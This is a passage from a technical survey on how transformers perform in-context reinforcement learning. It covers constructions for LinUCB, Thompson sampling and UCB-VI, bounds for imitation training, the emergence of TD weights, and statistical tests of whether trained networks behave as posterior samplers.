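The first group of layers finds $\hat w$ by gradient descent, with one step per layer. In one head, the query holds the current estimate and the key for a past round holds $a_j$ and $-r_j$, so their dot product is the prediction error $a_j^\top \hat w - r_j$. The head multiplies each error by $-\eta a_j$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and adds the results to the estimate. The SARSA layer had the same arrangement, with a TD error in place of this prediction error.

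ReLU attention sets negative errors to zero, so a second head with the signs reversed handles them. A third head applies the penalty. Its position terms make the query-key product negative for every earlier token, so that it reads only the current one. A fourth head and the feed-forward network add momentum, which turns the method into accelerated gradient descent.

The proof requires a number of layers roughly proportional to $T$ for gradient descent without momentum, and to $\sqrt T$ with momentum. Suppose there are 200 rounds, the penalty is 1, the allowed error in $\hat w$ is 0.01, and the actions, true weights and noise are no larger than 1. The formulas then give 16,955 layers without momentum and 978 with it. These depths are sufficient for the proof, but the network may need fewer layers.

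A second group of layers uses the same method to find $\Lambda^{-1}a_k$ for all the actions in parallel, with four heads per action. Attention then computes the products $a_k^\top\hat w$ and $a_k^\top\Lambda^{-1}a_k$. One feed-forward network approximates the square root of the second product with a piecewise linear function, and another combines the result with the first product to give the action's score. The final softmax almost always picks the highest-scoring action, but it cannot give the others a probability of exactly zero, so the theorem covers a slightly softened version of LinUCB that chooses actions by softmax.

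### Thompson sampling without an internal draw

For Thompson sampling, Lin and colleagues assume that $w^*$ comes from a Gaussian prior and that the noise is Gaussian. The belief about $w^*$ is then also Gaussian, with a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $C$. A draw from it has the form $\mu + C^{1/2}z$, where $z$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers, so the sampled value of action $k$ is

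$$a_k^\top\mu + (C^{1/2}a_k)^\top z .$$

The probability that action $k$ has the highest sampled value depends only on the means $y_k = a_k^\top\mu$ and the vectors $x_k = C^{1/2}a_k$. With two actions it has a simple form,

$$P(\text{B}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{y_B - y_A}{\|x_B - x_A\|}\right),$$

where $\Phi(u)$ is the chance that a standard Gaussian number falls below $u$. In the example, $x_A$ and $x_B$ are perpendicular with lengths 0.5 and 1, so the distance between them is about 1.12. The formula gives $\Phi(-0.09)$, which is the earlier 46%.

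The network computes $\mu$ by the same accelerated regression as before. It then needs the square root of a matrix, which one layer cannot compute directly. A Padé decomposition approximates the square root by a sum of terms that involve only matrix inverses, which gradient descent can apply to a vector. The construction first applies the square root of the inverse covariance to each action. Another group of gradient-descent layers then converts the results to the required $x_k$, and a feed-forward network turns the means and vectors into a log-probability for each action.

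These steps are all deterministic. The network outputs the probability that each action is best, and the only randomness comes when a program samples an action from those probabilities. A transformer can therefore produce the same action probabilities as posterior sampling without ever sampling a task from the posterior. Even a network with exactly the construction's weights would contain no sampled task, so searching for one would fail.

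The feed-forward step is the weakest part of the proof. Lin and colleagues assume that a sum of ReLU units can approximate the log-probabilities, and the number of units needed determines the network's size. The short formula above is enough for two actions, but ten actions require nine simultaneous comparisons. They also assume a minimum distance between any two actions. As two actions become more alike, the formula's denominator approaches zero, and a tiny change in the means can reverse the probabilities.

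### UCB-VI for tasks with several steps

In a task with states, the least-tested action may be several steps away, so the agent has to plan a route to it. UCB-VI adds UCB bonuses to value iteration, which computes values backwards from the last step of an episode. From its record, the learner estimates the transition probabilities $\hat p$, and it gives each state and action a bonus $b(s,a)$ that shrinks with the number of tries. For each step $h$ of an episode of $H$ steps, it then computes

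$$Q_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + b(s,a) + \sum_{s'}\hat p(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s'), \qquad V_h(s) = \max_a Q_h(s,a),$$

and caps the values at the largest return possible.

Suppose one action in the starting state gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode, while another gives no reward and leads to state $u$. An action tried $n$ times gets a bonus of $1/\sqrt n$. The agent has tried both actions 100 times, so each gets a bonus of 0.1. The best-scoring action in $u$ gives a reward of 0.3, but the agent has tried it only four times, so its bonus is 0.5 and $u$ has a value of 0.8. Going to $u$ then has a value of $0 + 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9$, against 0.6 for the immediate reward, so the agent goes there to learn more. With bonuses only in the starting state, it would have taken the immediate reward.

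Lin and colleagues prove that a transformer with $2H+8$ layers reproduces a softened UCB-VI exactly, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. The depth grows with episode length because the backward calculation has to go step by step. It doesn't grow with the number of episodes, because attention can count any number of recorded transitions in one pass. The transformer must also be wide, since the number of heads grows as $HS^2m$ for $S$ states and $m$ actions. For a grid like Dark Room, with 81 states, five actions and 20 steps, it needs only 48 layers, but $HS^2m$ is 656,100.

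UCB-VI is a model-based method, so transformers can run model-based exploration as well as TD updates.

Leaving out constants and, in the first two rows, logarithmic factors, the three constructions compare as follows, where $K$ is the number of episodes:

| | LinUCB | Thompson sampling | UCB-VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ | $2H+8$ |
| Heads per layer | $4m$ | $mT^{1/4}$ | $HS^2m$ |
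| Error in log-probabilities | any chosen $\varepsilon$ | any chosen $\varepsilon$, with high probability | none |
| Regret with unlimited training data | $d\sqrt T\log T$ | $d\sqrt T\log(Td)$ | $H^2\sqrt{SmK} + H^3S^2m$, up to logarithms |

In each case regret grows more slowly than the amount of experience, so the average loss goes to zero. The Thompson sampling bound is averaged over tasks drawn from the prior. Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs*, had proved a bound of about $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ that holds even when an adversary chooses which actions are available.

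### What supervised training is guaranteed to copy

Lin and colleagues separately analyze training in which one algorithm gathers histories, an expert labels each step with an action, and the network learns to predict the labels. They prove that with enough histories, the network imitates the expert's average action probabilities given the record so far. If A is the best arm in 70% of the tasks compatible with a record and B in the other 30%, an expert who knows the task will choose A and B in those proportions. The network then learns to output 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B.

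The algorithm the network learns thus depends on what the expert knows. Algorithm distillation yields a copy of the source algorithm, and decision pretraining yields Thompson sampling, as Ortega and colleagues had argued. The theorem also covers an expert who guesses the best action from the complete history, including later rounds. If the distribution of those guesses differs from the true posterior, there is an additional error.

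The new part is a bound for a finite number $n$ of training histories. With rewards no larger than 1 in size, the total reward over $T$ rounds differs from that of the imitated algorithm by at most

$$c\,T^2\sqrt{\mathcal R}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N\,T/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{real}}}\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $c$ is a constant and $\mathcal N$ measures how many distinct behaviours the architecture can produce. The term $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}$ measures how badly the best available weights fit the algorithm, and the constructions are in the theory to show that this term can be small.

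The factor $\mathcal R$ measures the mismatch between the algorithm that gathered the histories, with action probabilities $p_0$, and the imitated one, with probabilities $p_E$:

$$\mathcal R = \mathbb E\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p_E(a_t)}{p_0(a_t)}\right],$$

averaged over histories that the imitated algorithm would produce. When the two are the same, as in algorithm distillation, $\mathcal R = 1$. When random choices among five arms gather the data and the imitated algorithm is deterministic, every factor is 5. After 30 rounds $\mathcal R$ is about $10^{21}$, and the bound is useless.

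The mismatch matters because the network must eventually act on histories that its own actions produce. In 200 random pulls of five arms, each arm gets about 40, but a good learner may pull one arm 150 times. The random data contain practically no such histories. It is enough to draw a tenth of the training histories from the imitated algorithm, which keeps $\mathcal R$ at or below 10 for histories of any length.

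Lin and colleagues tested this on five-armed bandits. Thompson sampling generated none, a tenth, half or all of the training data, and random choice generated the rest. The less data came from Thompson sampling, the higher the regret, as the theorem predicts. But the transformer trained only on random data still followed Thompson sampling for about the first 30 rounds, so the bound is far too pessimistic in that case.

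The bound also overestimates how much data is needed. For LinUCB, the training term falls to the size of LinUCB's own regret only when the number of training histories, $n$, is about $T^{6.5}m^3$, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 200 rounds ($T$) and ten actions ($m$), that is nearly $10^{18}$ histories. The experiment used 100,000, and the transformer's regret was only slightly above LinUCB's. On five-armed bandits, the training labels affected how well the transformer explored. A transformer trained on UCB's choices had the same regret as UCB, while one trained on optimal actions matched Thompson sampling, which did worse than UCB on these tasks.

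### Looking inside networks trained on bandits

The weights in these constructions are so intricate that training seems unlikely to find them. The trained network in the LinUCB experiment cannot be a copy of the construction, because it is too small. It had eight layers, four heads per layer and internal vectors of 32 numbers. The construction would use up to 40 heads, and a single token would have to hold ten action vectors of five numbers each, or 50 numbers. Lin and colleagues also noticed that their transformers did poorly when the reward distribution shifted or the number of rounds increased, whereas LinUCB doesn't depend on a training distribution in this way. They leave open which algorithm the trained networks actually run.

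The trained network might still run UCB with fewer layers. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) prove in *Agentic In-Context Learning* that three layers are enough for UCB in an ordinary bandit. UCB needs only the number of pulls and the sum of rewards for each arm, and one attention layer can compute both by averaging over the record and multiplying by its length. Feed-forward networks then compute the average rewards and bonuses. Three layers are enough for any fixed maximum number of pulls, although a higher maximum may require larger feed-forward networks. LinUCB also needs only two sums from the record, so a similar construction with few layers should exist if a wide feed-forward network approximates the matrix inverse.

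No study appears to have traced the circuit that a bandit-trained transformer uses to compute averages and bonuses. In the closest experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer to copy UCB on four-armed bandits, with up to 16 pulls per history. On average, only 0.009 of the probability would have to move between actions to make the transformer's distribution match UCB's, compared with 0.49 for an untrained transformer.

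They then fitted a linear probe, a simple decoder, to recover the pull counts and reward sums from the network's internal vectors. On the trained network, its error was 0.006, on a scale where guessing the average would give roughly 1. On the untrained transformer, the error was 1. Shuffling the rewards between histories raised the trained network's error to 0.74. The error presumably stayed below 1 because the probe could still recover the counts from the actions.

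Training therefore made the counts and sums easy to read from the network's activity. This is consistent with UCB, but also with greedy choice, which needs both quantities to compute an average, and with Thompson sampling, which needs them to compute a posterior. Chen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a transformer acting as a posterior sampler in a Gaussian bandit also depends on the record only through these counts and sums. The experiment did not probe for the bonus, which is the feature specific to UCB, or include a lesion to test whether the network uses the counts and sums. A stronger test would be to look for a quantity that shrinks as an arm's count grows, switch it off and see whether the network becomes greedy.

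Another experiment by Wu and colleagues illustrates why the statistics a transformer stores are not enough to identify its exploration algorithm. An agent had to identify which of four hidden answers was correct, and could first query several noisy tools, with a penalty for each query. When trained on the final outcome, the agent made choices close to those of the optimal planner, which takes into account what later queries could add. When trained on a reward for immediate progress, it made choices close to those of a short-sighted rule, which values a query only by how much it improves an answer given straight afterwards.

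On 1,024 histories where the planner and the short-sighted rule disagree, the network trained on outcomes agreed with the planner 89% of the time, and the network trained on immediate progress agreed with the short-sighted rule 87% of the time. A probe recovered the correct beliefs about the hidden answer almost equally well from both networks, with errors of 0.021 and 0.024, so they explored differently despite holding much the same information.

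How accuracy changes with longer histories gives an indirect clue about how the transformer computes UCB. When Wu and colleagues doubled the history length, the transformer's mismatch with UCB grew by 0.010, while the mismatch for a transformer trained to copy Q-learning grew by 0.051. Q-learning is harder to compress into a few layers because each update depends on the values left by the previous one, whereas UCB's counts and sums can be added up in any order. We would expect this result if the UCB network collected its statistics in parallel, but the tasks also differed in other ways, and Wu and colleagues do not treat the result as showing how the network works.

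## Whether training produces the constructed weights

The transformer trained to imitate LinUCB was too small to contain the weights constructed for that algorithm. The TD construction for linear attention is simple enough to compare with a trained network's weights entry by entry, as Wang and colleagues did.

### Weights learned from value prediction

They trained the network with TD, applied from outside to its weights $\theta$. The network receives a record from a random task and estimates the value of a later state $S$. Once the next reward $R$ and next state $S'$ are known, the weights change by

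$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,[R + \gamma\,\hat v_\theta(S') - \hat v_\theta(S)]\,\nabla_\theta \hat v_\theta(S),$$

where $\hat v_\theta$ is the network's output.

The tasks were Boyan's chains with random transition probabilities, rewards and features. The network had three layers that shared the same $P$ and $Q$. Each state had four features, so $P$ and $Q$ were nine-by-nine matrices, with 162 freely trainable entries in total. The construction needs only nine of them to be nonzero: one in $P$ and eight in $Q$, on the diagonals of two four-by-four blocks.

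After 4,000 tasks, the matrices averaged over 30 training runs closely matched this pattern. The bottom-right entry of $P$ had grown while the others stayed near zero. In $Q$, the two diagonals summed to about $-4$ and $4$, as they do in the construction, and the remaining entries were small. Wang and colleagues rescaled the matrices before comparing them, because doubling $P$ and halving $Q$ leaves the network's output unchanged. The match is therefore better evidence for the form of the update than for its step size.

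Training a single-layer network produced the version of $Q$ without the second block. The block always appeared in networks with two, three or four layers, where bootstrapping needs it. Wang and colleagues report that TD also emerged when the layers had separate weights, when the network used softmax attention, and when the tasks came from CartPole, a standard problem of balancing a pole on a moving cart.

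In *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and colleagues tested whether the network had copied the rule that trained it. They trained looped networks with 30 passes on 20,000 tasks, once with TD and once with Monte Carlo returns as the targets. Both methods produced the TD weights, with similar patterns of noise, so the training rule does not determine the rule the networks learn. But the networks had little opportunity to learn Monte Carlo, because their training prompts listed every state with its expected next features and contained no observed returns to average.

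The TD pattern also emerged in the network that writes out successive weight vectors. Xie and colleagues trained it on 5,000 tasks, with 16 weight vectors written per task, and let every matrix entry change. Across ten runs, only the blocks used in the construction grew.

### Why the tasks have to vary

TD did not emerge when Wang and colleagues kept either the transition probabilities or the features the same in every task. They conclude that the training tasks have to be difficult enough.

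A likely reason is that the weights can store anything that never changes. If $T$ is the table of transition probabilities and $r$ the list of rewards, the true values are

$$v = (I - \gamma T)^{-1} r .$$

When the transitions are fixed, the matrix that multiplies $r$ is the same for every task. A network can learn that matrix during training and use the record only to find the rewards, without bootstrapping. The recurrent agents in the two-step task had a similar shortcut, because the task's transition probabilities never changed either.

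Variation in the training tasks affects both which algorithm a network learns and how widely it generalises. A network trained on many tasks with the same dynamics could predict values accurately and improve with a longer record, yet fail when the dynamics change.

### An invariant set: training cannot leave

The weakest of the theorems about training concerns an invariant set, a set of weights that training never leaves once it has entered. Wang and colleagues prove this for a one-layer network and for the average update over all tasks. Their set contains the matrices

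$$P = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & \eta \end{bmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{bmatrix} cI & 0 & 0 \\ c'I & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

for any numbers $\eta$, $c$ and $c'$.

The proof uses symmetry. It assumes that the features are independent of the dynamics and rewards, and that reordering the features or flipping their signs does not change their distribution. If the average update changed an entry of $Q$ that links the first feature to the second, flipping the sign of the first feature would reverse that change. But the flip must also leave the average the same, so the change is zero. This keeps the blocks diagonal. A similar argument, using reordering, shows that all the entries on a block's diagonal change by the same amount.

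TD is only part of this set. A network in the set outputs

$$\hat v(S_q) = -\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i\,\bigl(c\,\phi_{i-1}^\top\phi_q + c'\gamma\,\phi_i^\top\phi_q\bigr),$$

which is a TD update only if $c' = 0$. Otherwise, a reward also changes the value of the state that the agent reached. The set even includes $\eta = 0$, which gives every state a value of zero. The theorem does not show that training enters the set, or that it moves toward $c' = 0$ once there.

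### A global minimum: no weights score better

Three later papers prove that the TD weights are a global minimum of a loss, meaning that no other weights have a lower one. The loss is the size of the average training update:

$$J(\theta) = \bigl\|\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta \hat v_\theta(S)\,]\,\bigr\| ,$$

where $\delta$ is the error in the outer training rule. It is zero when the updates from different tasks and states cancel out, so training on average has no tendency to move the weights.

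The loss $J$ can be zero even when the value estimates are inaccurate. With Monte Carlo targets, for instance, the average update follows the slope of the squared error, so $J$ is zero wherever that slope is zero, even at a peak of the error. The TD weights are a better solution because their estimates approach the true values as depth grows. However, the residual-gradient weights also fit the pattern that the theorem allows, and that method reaches the true values too if the dynamics are known and the step size is small enough. The theorem therefore does not explain why training produced the TD weights rather than the residual-gradient weights.

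Wang and colleagues prove the result for looped linear attention with a complete list of states in the prompt. After $L$ passes, the expected TD error is at most $\gamma^L$ times the largest reward. The gradient, which measures how much the output responds to the weights, grows no faster than about $L^2$. Since $\gamma^L$ eventually shrinks faster than $L^2$ grows, $J$ goes to zero as $L$ increases. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and with constants left out, however, the bound on $J$ is still about 20 after the 30 passes used in the experiments and falls below 1 only after 76. The actual loss may be much smaller.

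The proof also fixes most of the matrix entries in advance. In $P$, only the bottom row can vary, and its last entry must be 1. In $Q$, the last row and column must be zero. $J$ counts only updates to the free entries, so the theorem does not show that training would keep the others at their fixed values. The experiments are stronger evidence on this point, because linear networks with every entry free still learned the pattern.

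For softmax attention, Xie and colleagues prove a similar result under stricter conditions. The contraction condition, which requires each state to put most of its attention weight on its own visits, must hold in every training task. The number of recorded transitions $n$ must also go to infinity before the number of layers does, because the bound contains a term proportional to

$$\frac{L\,(2+\gamma)^{2L}}{n}.$$

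At $\gamma = 0.9$ and ten layers, this is about $1.8 \times 10^{10}/n$, so the bound would be very loose even with a context of a billion transitions.

Their experiment used three softmax layers with shared weights and 3,000 tasks. They fixed some weight entries so that no layer could overwrite the features or rewards. The learned weights computed the TD error, which is the reward plus the discounted next value minus the current value. This pattern began to form only after transitions were placing a moderate share of their attention on themselves, which fits the role of the contraction condition. But the published matrices, averaged over five runs, come from the point in training when they best matched the construction, so they show that training reached TD-like weights but not whether it stayed there.

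The third proof, by Xie and colleagues, covers the network that writes out weight vectors. It shows that if each training record is long enough, though still finite, the vectors approach the record's TD solution, where the corrections cancel, as the number of written vectors grows. This proof also fixes most of the matrix entries beforehand. All the training records come from a single task, so the theorem cannot explain why varied tasks matter. In the experiments on deeper linear networks, fixing the dynamics or the features prevented TD from emerging, so training on a set of tasks can fail to find weights that are optimal for those tasks.

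### Local convergence: training arrives from nearby

Liang and Lai prove that training reaches the constructed weights if it starts close enough to them. Unlike the networks trained to predict values, theirs have a teacher. For each window of experience, a program computes the correct SARSA update $w_{\text{SARSA}}$, and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|w'_\theta - w_{\text{SARSA}}\bigr\|^2 ,$$

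where $w'_\theta$ is the layer's output. The question is therefore whether a network can learn an update rule from examples of it, which is easier than discovering the rule by predicting values.

With infinitely small training steps, the loss falls at least as fast as $e^{-2\mu t}$ for some positive rate $\mu$, and the weights converge to an exact version of the construction. The construction has many exact versions because multiplying one matrix by $c$ and dividing the other by $c$ leaves the output unchanged. Liang and Lai prove a corresponding theorem for actor-critic.

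Besides bounded features, rewards and weight vectors, the theorem requires enough variety in the training data to expose any mistake in the network's weights. Liang and Lai call these the richness conditions:

- The current weight vector $w$ must vary in every direction. If it were always zero, the TD error would equal the reward, and training could not correct the matrix entries that multiply $w$.
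- The features and the visited state-action pairs must vary, which requires some exploration.
- The TD errors must still carry information. Near the SARSA solution the average correction is close to zero, so it is better to train on many tasks briefly than on a few tasks for a long time.
- Mistakes in the attention matrix must not cancel mistakes in the value matrix.

Liang and Lai estimated these quantities for their own training tasks. The three measures of variety were 0.154, 0.043 and 0.0039, and all must be above zero for the theorem to apply. The measure of cancellation was 0.885, where 1 would mean complete cancellation. They checked the second condition for 18 values of $w$, although it has to hold for every possible $w$.

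All the theorem's conditions appear to hold, but it covers only a tiny region. Putting these estimates and the experiment's feature and reward ranges into the theorem's formula gives a maximum starting distance of less than 0.00002. The experiment started from small random weights, more than 4 units from the nearest exact version. Some blocks were set to zero because the theory shows that they then stay at zero. The theorem explains why training converges once the weights are very close to an exact version, but not how they get that close from a random start.

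In practice, training came very close to the constructed weights. Liang and Lai compared the trained and constructed weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two matrices are equal up to a positive scale factor. For SARSA, the similarity of the attention block was 0.411 after 100 tasks, 0.980 after 500 and 1.000 after 5,000. They also tested versions of MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill and the state is a continuous position and speed. The similarities of the attention and value blocks reached 1.000 and 0.997 after 10,000 tasks.

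Learned weights can closely match the constructed ones without the network running the algorithm well. After 500 tasks, the actor-critic network's two blocks had cosine similarities of 0.973 and 0.988 to the constructed weights, but its average return was 0.18, against 0.39 for the teacher. Small errors can build up because the test applies the layer 3,000 times in a row, and cosine similarity ignores errors in the step size.

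### Linear, ReLU and softmax attention

Liang and Lai repeated the SARSA training with other kinds of attention. The table gives the average return on 100 held-out tasks after 100 updates in context. The SARSA teacher scored 0.403.

| Attention | 100 training tasks | 500 training tasks | 1,000 training tasks | 5,000 training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one head | 0.290 | 0.387 | 0.370 | 0.404 |
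| ReLU, one head | 0.112 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 0.219 |
| ReLU, two heads | 0.055 | 0.200 | 0.273 | 0.402 |
| Softmax, one head | 0.076 | 0.125 | 0.121 | 0.110 |
| Softmax, two heads | 0.104 | 0.114 | 0.139 | 0.136 |

In the construction, the attention weight on a transition is its TD error, which can be positive or negative. ReLU attention replaces negative weights with zero, so a single head with the constructed weights would learn only from outcomes that were better than expected. Two heads can recover the full error because $\max(0,x) - \max(0,-x) = x$. Training produced a solution with two ReLU heads, although it took more tasks than training with linear attention.

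If every TD error in a window is zero, SARSA leaves $w$ unchanged. A softmax head with the constructed weights would still change it, because attention weights must sum to one. The head would attend to all transitions equally and add a multiple of their average features. A second head with opposite scores could subtract this unwanted part. But when both softmaxes are nearly flat, the difference between the weights they give a transition is roughly proportional to its TD error minus the average error, and the SARSA update depends on that average. Liang and Lai conclude that softmax would need more heads to approximate the update.

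Liang and Lai's result is compatible with that of Xie and colleagues, whose softmax network avoids the problem because its attention weights measure similarity, which never needs to be negative, and its value vectors, which can have either sign, carry the TD errors. Its training also rewarded accurate values, so the network could use a rule that suits softmax, whereas Liang and Lai required an exact copy of SARSA.

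Neither experiment used an ordinary transformer. Xie and colleagues built the memory cells and the shift between neighbouring columns into their model, and Liang and Lai used a single attention layer without a feed-forward network. More heads and layers might allow a softmax transformer to approximate SARSA, but its weights would no longer match a short construction, so researchers would need other evidence to identify the algorithm.

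## In-context learning as updating a posterior

Even when a network's trained weights don't match any short construction, researchers can compare its choices with those predicted by theory. Theory predicts that decision-pretrained transformers do posterior sampling, as do recurrent networks that imitate an expert.

### Why the best prediction is a posterior

Suppose two arms have independent chances of paying, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Arm 1 has paid 3 times in 4 pulls and arm 2 once in 2. Bayes' rule turns the uniform priors into the densities $20p^3(1-p)$ for arm 1's chance $p$ and $6q(1-q)$ for arm 2's chance $q$. For a given $p$, the probability that $q$ is lower is $3p^2 - 2p^3$, so the probability that arm 1 is better is

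$$\int_0^1 20p^3(1-p)\,(3p^2-2p^3)\,dp = \frac{5}{7}.$$

Arm 1 is therefore the correct label in 5/7 of the training tasks that produce this record. A network that gives arm 1 probability $m$ has an average loss of $-\tfrac57\log m - \tfrac27\log(1-m)$, which is lowest at $m = 5/7$. If the network samples its action from its output, it picks arm 1 with probability 5/7, as a posterior sampler would, whereas a greedy learner would always pick arm 1. The order of the pulls doesn't matter, because the densities depend only on how often each arm succeeded and failed.

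*Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) shows that this result depends on the loss. With squared error, a common choice for continuous actions such as prices, the best output is the average of the actions that might be optimal. A network that always outputs this average does not randomise, so it may never collect the evidence needed to tell the remaining tasks apart. The paper constructs cases in which such a network's regret grows in proportion to time. The networks trained in the paper avoided this problem, probably because small errors in their outputs served as exploration.

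### The theorem and its assumptions

Lee and colleagues extend the argument to tasks with several steps. In this setting, posterior sampling draws one task at the start of an episode and follows the best policy for that task until the episode ends. A network that in effect drew a new task at every step could keep switching policies. In a corridor with a goal at one unknown end, for example, it would wander back and forth.

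To prevent this, the theorem gives the network an extra input: the states visited so far in the episode, each with its optimal action. In training, these actions are true labels. In use, the network's own actions take their place, so after going left once it treats left as correct and keeps going. Let $\xi$ be any sequence of states and actions in an episode, $D$ the record and $\tau$ the true task. The theorem states that

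$$P_{\text{network}}(\xi \mid D, \tau) = P_{\text{posterior sampling}}(\xi \mid D, \tau).$$

The main assumption is that the network has learned the conditional probabilities of the training data exactly, for every possible record. The training data must also give every relevant record some probability, and whoever collected the records must have chosen actions using only what the record showed at the time. Lee and colleagues call this last condition compliance. It matters because the posterior is

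$$p(\tau \mid D) \propto p(\tau)\prod_i p(a_i \mid s_i, D_{i-1})\; p(r_i, s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, \tau).$$

Under compliance, the action probabilities don't involve $\tau$ and cancel out, so records from random choice and from Thompson sampling lead to the same ideal network. An expert who knows the task violates compliance, because four pulls of arm 1 would by themselves suggest that arm 1 is best. When Lee and colleagues mixed expert choices into the training records, the network came to resemble a pessimistic rule that prefers well-tested arms.

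The prior also comes from the training tasks. Lee and colleagues trained a network on linear bandits, using records from a version of Thompson sampling that ignored the linear structure. The network used the structure anyway and nearly matched LinUCB. For tasks with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, their regret bound over $K$ episodes is $C H^{3/2} S\sqrt{AK}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. $C$ is an upper bound on how many times more likely any task is in testing than in training.

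Lee and colleagues left out the extra input in their grid experiments, so the theorem describes those networks only approximately. In bandits, an episode has one step, so the extra input is empty and the theorem applies directly.

### Two conditions for a posterior sampler

Whether a trained network comes close enough to the ideal is an empirical question. Chen and colleagues test it using the definition of a posterior sampler given earlier, which in symbols requires a prior over tasks $\theta$ and a fixed rule $K$ such that

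$$\pi(a \mid D) = \int K(a \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta .$$

In Thompson sampling, $K$ puts all its probability on the best action for $\theta$. The definition also allows other rules, such as the behaviour of a source algorithm that the network imitates.

The first condition that follows is sufficient-statistic invariance, which means that two records with the same evidence about the task must produce the same action probabilities. In Bernoulli bandits, where each reward is 0 or 1, and in Gaussian bandits with known noise, the evidence consists of the number of pulls $N_a$ and total reward $S_a$ for each arm. In linear bandits, it consists of the sums $\sum_t x_t x_t^\top$ and $\sum_t r_t x_t$, where $x_t$ is the feature vector of the arm pulled.

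Chen and colleagues altered records in two ways that preserve these quantities. They either sorted the pulls from lowest to highest reward or replaced an arm's rewards with their average plus random noise, adjusted to keep the total the same. The second method doesn't work for Bernoulli rewards, which must be 0 or 1.

The other condition is the martingale property, which requires that a learner can't expect its own simulated future to change its mind in a particular direction:

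$$\mathbb{E}\,[\pi(a \mid D_{n+m}) \mid D_n] = \pi(a \mid D_n),$$

where $D_{n+m}$ adds $m$ simulated pulls to a record of $n$. In the two-arm example, the posterior probability that arm 1 pays on its next pull is 2/3. A payment would raise the probability of choosing arm 1 from 0.714 to 0.774, and a failure would lower it to 0.595. The average is $\tfrac23(0.774) + \tfrac13(0.595) = 0.714$, the same as before the pull.

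A decision-pretrained transformer predicts only actions, so it cannot simulate rewards. Chen and colleagues therefore trained two variants with an additional output head for rewards. DPT′ predicts the optimal action and its reward, while GDPT predicts the next action and reward in records produced by Thompson sampling.

### Results of the tests

The networks were small, with four layers and internal vectors of 32 numbers. They had five arms to choose from, or ten in linear bandits. For the invariance tests, Chen and colleagues compared the action probabilities before and after the alteration on 5,000 records, each from a different task. They combined the differences in Hotelling's statistic,

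$$T^2 = N\,\bar Z^\top S^{-1}\bar Z,$$

where $N$ is the number of records, $\bar Z$ is the average difference for all arms but one, and $S$ is the covariance of the differences. The last arm is redundant because the differences sum to zero. A large $T^2$ gives a small p-value, the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the true average were zero.

Every invariance test rejected the condition at the 5% level. The table shows the largest p-value, and therefore the weakest rejection, for each network and type of bandit.

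| Network | Gaussian | Bernoulli | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-pretrained transformer | $5.7\times10^{-108}$ | $4.8\times10^{-80}$ | $2.3\times10^{-4}$ |
| DPT′ | $9.3\times10^{-19}$ | $2.1\times10^{-111}$ | $2.7\times10^{-11}$ |
| GDPT | $7.4\times10^{-43}$ | $1.5\times10^{-18}$ | $3.2\times10^{-29}$ |

For the martingale tests, Chen and colleagues generated 5,000 continuations from a fixed starting record. DPT′ failed all 80 tests, and GDPT failed 78. The two it passed were both in Bernoulli bandits, with p-values of 0.099 and 0.094.

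They then removed sensitivity to order from the decision-pretrained transformer and DPT′, and retested them in Gaussian bandits. The new versions had no positional information, let every token attend to every other, and averaged the results. Sorting a record no longer made a difference, but the new versions still failed every reward-replacement test and every martingale test, so order sensitivity is not the main cause of the violations.

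Despite these failures, GDPT's regret in Gaussian bandits closely followed that of Thompson sampling. Many differences in action probabilities barely change regret. If two arms average 0.70 and 0.69, moving 10 percentage points of probability from the better arm to the worse one adds only 0.001 to regret per pull, or 0.5 over 500 pulls.

### How large the violations are

The p-values are tiny partly because there are so many records. For example, if sorting shifts the probability of arm 1 in a two-armed bandit by half a percentage point on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points between records, then 5,000 records give a $T^2$ of 50 and a p-value of about $10^{-12}$.

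Dividing $T^2$ by the number of records removes this effect. For the decision-pretrained transformer in Gaussian bandits, the p-values for sorting imply an average shift of about 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations in the combination of arms where the shift is clearest. The weakest result in linear bandits implies a shift of about 0.08 standard deviations. These shifts are systematic, but they don't show how much the choices change, because a standard deviation here could be a large or a small change in probability.

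The altered records are also unlike anything in training. If 25 of 50 Bernoulli pulls succeeded, only about one ordering in $10^{14}$ puts all the failures first. The replacement noise for Gaussian rewards has a standard deviation of roughly 0.58, nearly twice the 0.3 of real rewards. Training does very little to make the network handle such records correctly, so it could fail these tests badly and still be close to a posterior sampler on ordinary records. Random shuffling would produce more typical records, but Chen and colleagues' test could not use it because the average difference would be zero by symmetry when the arms were chosen at random.

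Some failures might instead come from a posterior for a different model of the task. A learner that did not know the noise level could reasonably respond to greater scatter in the rewards, and one that thought the arms could change could reasonably treat a sorted record as a trend. Neither model is correct for the training tasks, but a network might have learned something like one of them. The definition requires a single fixed task, so even a posterior sampler for changing arms would fail the test.

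The martingale test avoids unnatural records, at least at first, because the network generates the continuation itself. But the test has a different problem for DPT′, whose reward head learns the best arm's reward, which is higher than the chosen arm's average reward. In the two-arm example, arm 2 gives a reward half the time on average, but 71% of the time in tasks where it is the better arm. An exact posterior sampler that simulated rewards this way would also drift. After one simulated pull, its probability for arm 1 would fall from 0.714 to 0.707 on average.

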